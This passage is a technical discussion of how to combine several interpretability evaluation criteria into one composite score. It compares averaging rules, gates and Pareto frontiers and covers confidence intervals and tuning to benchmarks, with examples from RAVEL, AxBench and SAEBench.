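Equal weights also favor whichever quality the most criteria measure. Reconstruction and probing both measure what is in the vector, so that quality gets two-thirds of the weight. If we average those two scores first, and then average the result with the intervention score, P gets 0.50 and Q still gets 0.60. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that produce videos, also averages related checks before combining the groups, so adding a check to a group doesn't increase that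 group's weight.

A common way to check whether criteria overlap is to correlate their scores across the methods being compared. Wong and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.7 or more as a warning. Park and Kim (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on single questions and accuracy on several questions at once in *PRISM-VLM*, a benchmark for small models that answer questions about images. They kept both measures because the second separates the models more, but keeping both also gives ordinary accuracy more influence on the total score.

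In *HoloCosm*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared model rankings on 85 measures from 15 sets of benchmark results and found that measures within the same benchmark often agreed weakly or even ranked models in opposite orders. Measures that correlate can also stop correlating once someone optimizes one of them. In the NLAs that Bazzani and Mossing followed, all scores rose at first, but some later fell while reconstruction kept improving.

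Another option is to score each competitor with the weights that favor it most, provided that no competitor would score above 1 with those weights. Economists call this the "benefit of the doubt". Wong and colleagues use it because they see no principled way to fix the weights, but they count it as a weakness that 7 of their 39 organizations got a perfect score, several with nearly all the weight on one measure. P and Q would also both get a perfect score, P with all the weight on reconstruction and Q with all the weight on intervention.

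### Four ways to combine the scores

For k scores s₁ to sₖ with equal weights, the usual rules are as follows.

| Rule | Formula | P | Q | Intervention score that P needs to match Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k | 0.65 | 0.60 | none: P wins even with 0 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₖ)^(1/k) | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Harmonic mean | k / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₖ) | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
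| Minimum | the smallest of s₁ to sₖ | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the arithmetic mean ranks P above Q. All four rules give the same result when the scores are equal, as Q's are. When the scores differ, the arithmetic mean is highest, followed by the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum.

The rules differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on reconstruction always cancels a loss of 0.1 on intervention. Under the geometric mean, doubling one score cancels halving another. The harmonic mean is stricter, because a small gain on a criterion raises the mean in proportion to 1/s², where s is the criterion's current score. For P, which scores 0.95 on reconstruction and 0.05 on intervention, a tiny gain on intervention raises the mean (0.95/0.05)² = 361 times as much as the same gain on reconstruction. The minimum allows no compensation,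 because it depends only on the weakest criterion and improving any other leaves it unchanged.

The arithmetic mean is a poor choice for testing the claim that the reader uses a certain part of the vector, because it lets good reconstruction make up for a failed intervention. It suits criteria that are noisy measurements of the same quality, such as IIA on several sets of similar prompts, where averaging reduces the noise.

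### When one score is close to zero

A weakness of the strict rules is that the result of a single swap can change the combined score a lot. Suppose P's intervention score of 0.05 comes from 20 swaps, one of which gave the predicted output. If two had given the predicted output, the intervention score would be 0.10. The harmonic mean would rise from 0.14 to 0.25, but the arithmetic mean only from 0.65 to 0.67. If none had, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum would all be 0.

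With one success in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 25%. Over that range, P's geometric mean runs from 0.10 to 0.61, slightly above Q's 0.60 at the upper end. So 20 swaps aren't enough to rank P and Q by the geometric mean, even though their scores of 0.36 and 0.60 look far apart.

A score can also be close to zero because of how the researchers defined it. Park and Kim combine seven scores with a harmonic mean. One of them measures whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user pushes back. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.08 on it, which helped lower its total to 0.31. But the test counted any change of answer as a failure, even after a mild request to reconsider. When Park and Kim counted only cases where the model adopted a wrong answer the user suggested, the score rose to 0.78. They consider this an upper bound, because a model that changes its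 answer earlier never sees the suggestion. Using 0.78 in the harmonic mean would raise Haiku's total to about 0.61. With an arithmetic mean, the same correction would raise the total only from 0.55 to 0.65.

Subtracting a floor makes this problem more common, because it moves mediocre scores toward zero and sometimes below it. The geometric and harmonic means don't work reliably with negative numbers, so researchers have to replace these with a small value. Zhang and colleagues use 0.05. If P's intervention score were at the floor, the geometric mean would be 0.36 with that replacement and 0.10 with a replacement of 0.001.

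The combined score also needs a rule for missing scores. If nobody had run the intervention test on P, the average of its remaining scores would be 0.95, which is higher than if it had taken the test and failed. Zhang and colleagues also leave out missing parts and adjust the weights, but they flag such results and warn that they shouldn't be ranked directly against complete ones.

### Reporting uncertainty

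A composite score should have a confidence interval, and a bootstrap is the simplest way to get one. To compare two explanations, researchers sample the test texts with replacement to make a new set of the same size. They recompute every component and the total score for both explanations, record the difference between the totals, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the test set was large enough to separate the two explanations. Using the same resampled texts for both explanations matters because a hard text lowers both scores.

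The bootstrap fails when a score is zero, which is where a reliable interval matters most under strict rules. If none of 20 swaps worked, none will work in any resample, so the interval for that score has no width. An exact interval for a proportion, like the one above, doesn't have this problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives intervals for average intervention scores that remain valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they are satisfied.

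Resampling texts also misses the variation that would come from changing anything the researchers kept fixed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in automatic label scores comes from choices in the scoring pipeline. If so, an uncertainty interval based only on resampled texts will be much too narrow. The fairest remedy is to repeat the scoring with several reasonable pipelines.

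Weights and combining rules can be varied in the same way. A report on P and Q should state that Q wins under all the strict rules, and under the arithmetic mean if intervention has more than 39% of the weight. For Park and Kim, switching to any of the other three rules left the ranking of 42 models mostly unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.94, although some models moved by up to ten places between the arithmetic and the harmonic mean.

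### The average in RAVEL

RAVEL, the benchmark that tests whether an edit changes one attribute of a city and leaves the others alone, uses an arithmetic mean:

score = ½ (cause + isolation)

An edit that does nothing gets a cause score of about 0. If the model answers all the test questions correctly without the edit, the isolation score is 1, so the total is 50%. This is more than the 48.6% that SAE features scored on new entities. Huang and colleagues didn't report this baseline, which would be lower if the model got some of the questions wrong. But the formula can give the same score to a method that finds nothing and one that finds the right part but damages everything else. A harmonic mean would give both 0.

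The average also weights the attributes implicitly. A city has six attributes, so the isolation score for one attribute is an average over the other five, each of which makes up a tenth of the combined score. An edit to the continent that always changes the time zone as well therefore loses only 10 percentage points. Huang and colleagues give the cause and isolation scores for each attribute in an appendix, where such a failure would be visible.

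### The harmonic mean in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compare ways of detecting a concept in a language model's activations and of steering the model toward it. They take 500 concepts from the labels of public SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. In the detection test, a method has to tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it to bring in the concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The score for an answer is

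3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. The final score is the ordinary average over all answers.

The harmonic mean suits this test because it gives a score of 0 to a model that ignores the concept and answers normally. Such a model would get ratings of 0, 2 and 2, so an arithmetic mean would give it 1.33 out of 2.

AxBench combines the ratings for each answer before averaging over answers, and this order also affects the score. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each answer scores 0, so the average is 0. Averaging each rating over the two answers first would give 1, 1 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though each answer got 0 for either the concept or the instruction. With an arithmetic mean, the order would make no difference.

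These are some of the main results, averaged over both models and two layers of each:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE features | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning methods. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. The SAE features did poorly on both tests, and even simple baselines did better.

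The linear probe is a real counterpart to P. It detects concepts almost as well as the best method, but its direction is the worst of the four for steering. AxBench doesn't combine the two tests into one score. If it did, the ranking would depend on the rule used. With the steering scores divided by 2, the probe scores 0.49 and the SAE features score 0.39 under the arithmetic mean, but under the harmonic mean the probe scores 0.09 and the SAE features score 0.15.

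However, the total steering score is a poor measure of an explanation, because only the concept rating depends on a feature's label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore examine that rating separately when they test new labels for SAE features. They match features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and keep the 50 best matches. On several forums, the total steering score for these features was about as high as AxBench's score for LoRA, but below prompting. On the concept rating alone, the features came close to prompting. So these labels mostly describe what the features do, and much of the remaining gap in the total score comes from damage to the rest of the answer. The result covers only features chosen for their good matches, not typical ones.

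Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that were clearly about the right topic but that the judge had given a concept rating of 0. With a harmonic mean, each of these mistakes makes the answer's overall score 0.

### Results side by side in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports its measures for sparse autoencoders separately and states that they "cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score". Different users care about different things, the measures differ in scale and noise, and any set of weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

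One of those trade-offs involves dictionary size. When SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, label scores and loss recovered generally improved, but most designs separated concepts less cleanly. A total score might have stayed the same and hidden both changes. The benchmark does combine some scores, since its RAVEL measure averages cause and isolation.

### Gates, profiles and undominated methods

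A gate treats one criterion as a requirement. Only explanations that pass the intervention test are ranked, and the other criteria determine their order. With a threshold of 0.5, Q passes and P fails, however good P's reconstruction is. A gate suits causal claims better than any mean because, under a gate, associational evidence cannot make up for missing interventional evidence.

The threshold is hard to choose. Lin and colleagues use a pass/fail threshold for a different purpose, choosing a small set of test questions that preserves a benchmark's results. They draw 128 random sets, measure how much each distorts the ranking of models, and set the limit so that only the best quarter pass. A set that exceeds the limit is rejected, however accurate its scores are. An interpretability researcher could set a threshold in a similar way, by running many random or scrambled edits and requiring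 an explanation to beat 95% of them on cause, with a separate limit for isolation.

A gate should also take the size of the test into account. If 12 of 20 swaps work, the score is 0.60, but the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.81, so Q hasn't yet shown that it clears 0.5. With 120 of 200, the interval is 0.53 to 0.67 and it has. Near the threshold, a tiny difference still decides between a place in the ranking and none. Zhang and colleagues avoid such a jump by multiplying, so that a video's total can never exceed its score for completeness. The same idea for explanations would be

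total = intervention × √(reconstruction × probing)

which gives P 0.05 and Q 0.36.

A gate is only as reliable as the test it uses. The false explanation with a nonlinear map had an IIA of 100% on the toy encoder, so it would pass any threshold. A gate is unnecessary if the claim is only that a property is present in the vector.

A profile, which lists every score separately, shows differences that a total can hide. In Park and Kim's benchmark, Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemini 2.0 Flash have nearly equal totals, 0.569 and 0.570. But Qwen scores 0.89 on keeping its answer under pressure and Gemini only 0.31, while Gemini does better on the other six measures. These differences matter to someone choosing between the two models. Park and Kim treat the profile as the main result and the total as a summary.

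We can sometimes narrow down a profile without weights by removing every method that another one dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining methods form the Pareto frontier. An explanation with scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50 drops out because Q dominates it. But P and Q both stay, so the frontier doesn't answer the question we started with. An explanation that scored 0.96 on reconstruction and 0 on everything else would stay too. Fewer methods drop out when there are more criteria or when the criteria agree less.

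The frontier is most useful for two criteria with a known trade-off. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues recommend training each new type of SAE at several levels of sparsity and comparing whole curves, since many of their scores change with sparsity. A comparison at a single point on each curve could make one type look better only because it had more active features.

### Tuning to the score

When a composite score is used to compare methods, researchers will tune their methods to it, and the weights determine where they put their effort. Under the arithmetic mean, researchers who find reconstruction easier to improve than intervention accuracy can raise their score more by working on reconstruction. A strict rule directs work toward the criterion on which a method scores lowest, which is better if that criterion is sound. If the criterion has a loophole, however, the rule also gives researchers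 the largest reward for finding it.

Tuning a method to the score is reasonable when the score measures what researchers want. The best method in RAVEL, the version of DAS trained on both tests, minimizes the sum of a cause loss and an isolation loss, which closely resemble the two halves of the score. Its lead over SAEs, which are not trained on either half, is therefore partly due to this training.

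Choosing settings on one set of data and computing the final score on another protects against some of the harm. Chang and colleagues use one set of text pairs to find candidate parts, a second to choose settings such as the strength of the edit, and a third for the final score. AxBench chooses the steering strength on five instructions per concept and scores the method on five others. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on one layer and seven forums, and kept another layer and four forums for the final test.

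Without such a split, the winner's score is too high even if nobody does anything wrong. Suppose ten methods all have a true score of 0.60, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03. On average, the best of the ten will score about 0.65 on the original test set and 0.60 on a new one.

A flaw in the scoring rule persists when an explanation is tested on new data. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues give an extreme example for the two usual SAE criteria, reconstruction and sparsity. An SAE with unlimited features could use a different one for every activation, which would give perfect reconstruction with only one feature active at a time but explain nothing. It would score equally well on unseen texts. To catch this, researchers need to hold back a criterion as well as data. For instance, they could tune on reconstruction and cause scores, then test the result on isolation or on a network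 with a known mechanism.

### The case for one number

People often have to choose one explanation from several, and they combine the criteria when they do, even if they never write down a formula. A published formula at least lets others see and dispute the weights. Researchers who fix the formula before seeing the results also can't choose whichever of eight measures favors their own method. An automated search over thousands of SAE settings needs a single score too, at least to decide which candidates to keep.

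A composite score can also separate methods that its parts can't. In a bootstrap test, Park and Kim's total distinguished 97% of the 861 pairs of models, while average accuracy on the 15 benchmarks that supplied their questions distinguished 88.7%. They note that this separation is statistical and that they haven't shown that the total predicts how well a model works in practice. A formula could separate explanations just as reliably and still rank the false ones highest, as the arithmetic mean does with P.

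These arguments support publishing a total together with its parts. Park and Kim plan to release the results for every question, so that anyone who disagrees with their weights can compute a different total without rerunning the tests.
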